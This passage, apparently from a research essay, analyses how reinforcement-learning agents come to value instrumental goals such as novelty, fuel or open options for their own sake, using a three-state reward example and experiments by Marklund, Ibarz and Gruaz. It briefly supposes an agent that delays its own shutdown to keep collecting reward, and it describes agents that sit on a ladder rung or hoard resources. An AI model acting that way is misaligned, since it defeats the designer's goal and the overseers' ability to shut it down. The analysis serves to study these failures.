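The example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. From there, the agent can try to reach the instrumental goal, which gives −1, but each try succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step over the long run.

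Take ε = 0.01 and M = 20. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and brings a total reward of 19. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress:

| Policy | Average true reward | Average mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the terminal goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

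An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest possible average true reward. The terminal goal gives 20 times as much reward per visit, but the agent can visit it only once every 102 steps. Any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a mixture:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

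A state's value includes the reward that the best policy will collect later. In this example, the instrumental goal is worth 18.6 more than the common state, almost as much as the terminal goal (19.8 more). The best policy still goes to the terminal goal when the degree of conflation, β, is 0.05, but it stays at the instrumental goal when β is 0.07. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

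Such a mistake can arise when an algorithm learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, but an algorithm that ignores this will conclude that they like the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an algorithm learns the value function instead of the reward function if people compare single moves by their immediate reward plus what they expect to follow, but the algorithm assumes they consider only the immediate reward.

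Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. This reward was high when the agent climbed a ladder on the way to the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. A hypothetical case is an agent that people want to shut down. If it receives a little reward for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some other states are instrumentally valuable, easy to revisit and low in true reward.

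A novelty bonus also rewards a means. If the bonus fades with every visit, the agent can't collect it in one place forever, so the second condition holds only for a time. A noisy television keeps showing new observations, so the agent can stay in front of it and keep collecting the bonus. An episodic bonus resets at the start of each episode, but the agent still has to keep moving within the episode to collect it.

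The theorem also assumes that the agent fully optimizes the mistaken reward. A frozen network may seek novelty only out of habit, triggered by certain doors or screens, and need not seek it as thoroughly as an optimizer would. The example applies more closely the more an agent plans to reach states to which its network assigns high value.

### Resources and open options

Novelty is easy to study because designers often reward it. Resources, such as money or fuel, and open options, meaning the freedom to choose among many later actions, are also useful on a wide range of tasks. Agents can learn to value both without any bonus. Using novelty as a model for them requires allowing for three differences.

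Designers add the novelty bonus by hand, and the agent receives it whenever it visits an unfamiliar state, even a useless one. The agent should therefore learn to value novelty more easily than it learns to value resources, which lead to reward only when it uses them. An agent that has often gathered fuel and run out of time to burn it can learn that fuel isn't always worth having. In this respect, experiments with bonuses overstate how easily other instrumental values form.

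The same difference makes the value of novelty easier to remove than the value of fuel. A designer can learn the value of the bonus in a separate network and leave it out afterwards, as Morere and Ramos did. The value of fuel comes from the task's own reward, so it has no separate term to remove.

A novelty bonus also ends at a known time. After that, training can correct the agent whenever it visits new states that earn no reward, and an experimenter can compare its behaviour before and after. Resources usually stay useful throughout training, so training doesn't correct an agent that has begun to value them for their own sake. If an agent still values novelty after long training without the bonus, a learned preference for resources should be at least as durable, other things being equal. If the agent stops valuing novelty, we can infer little about resources, because training usually includes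 no period in which they stop being useful.

Finally, a room stops being new once the agent has entered it, so the agent has to go elsewhere for more novelty. A full fuel tank, by contrast, stays full after the agent has observed it. An agent that overvalues fuel can therefore hoard it and stay where it is, which fits the conditions that Marklund and colleagues describe. An agent that overvalues novelty is more likely to waste time wandering, so experiments on novelty may understate how much other misplaced values can keep an agent from its task.

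Seeking open options and seeking novelty can also pull an agent in opposite directions. Gruaz and colleagues tested several intrinsic rewards, including "naive empowerment", which is higher in states where the agent has many actions with different, predictable results. Agents that sought it explored badly in every kind of maze. They couldn't predict what their actions would do in unknown regions, so those regions seemed to offer few options, and the agents stayed where they had already been. In mazes with both a sink and a source, they usually stayed in the sink.

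Given a correct map, these agents spent most of their time in the source room, which has the most exits. Unlike a new room, the source room stayed just as attractive after thousands of visits.
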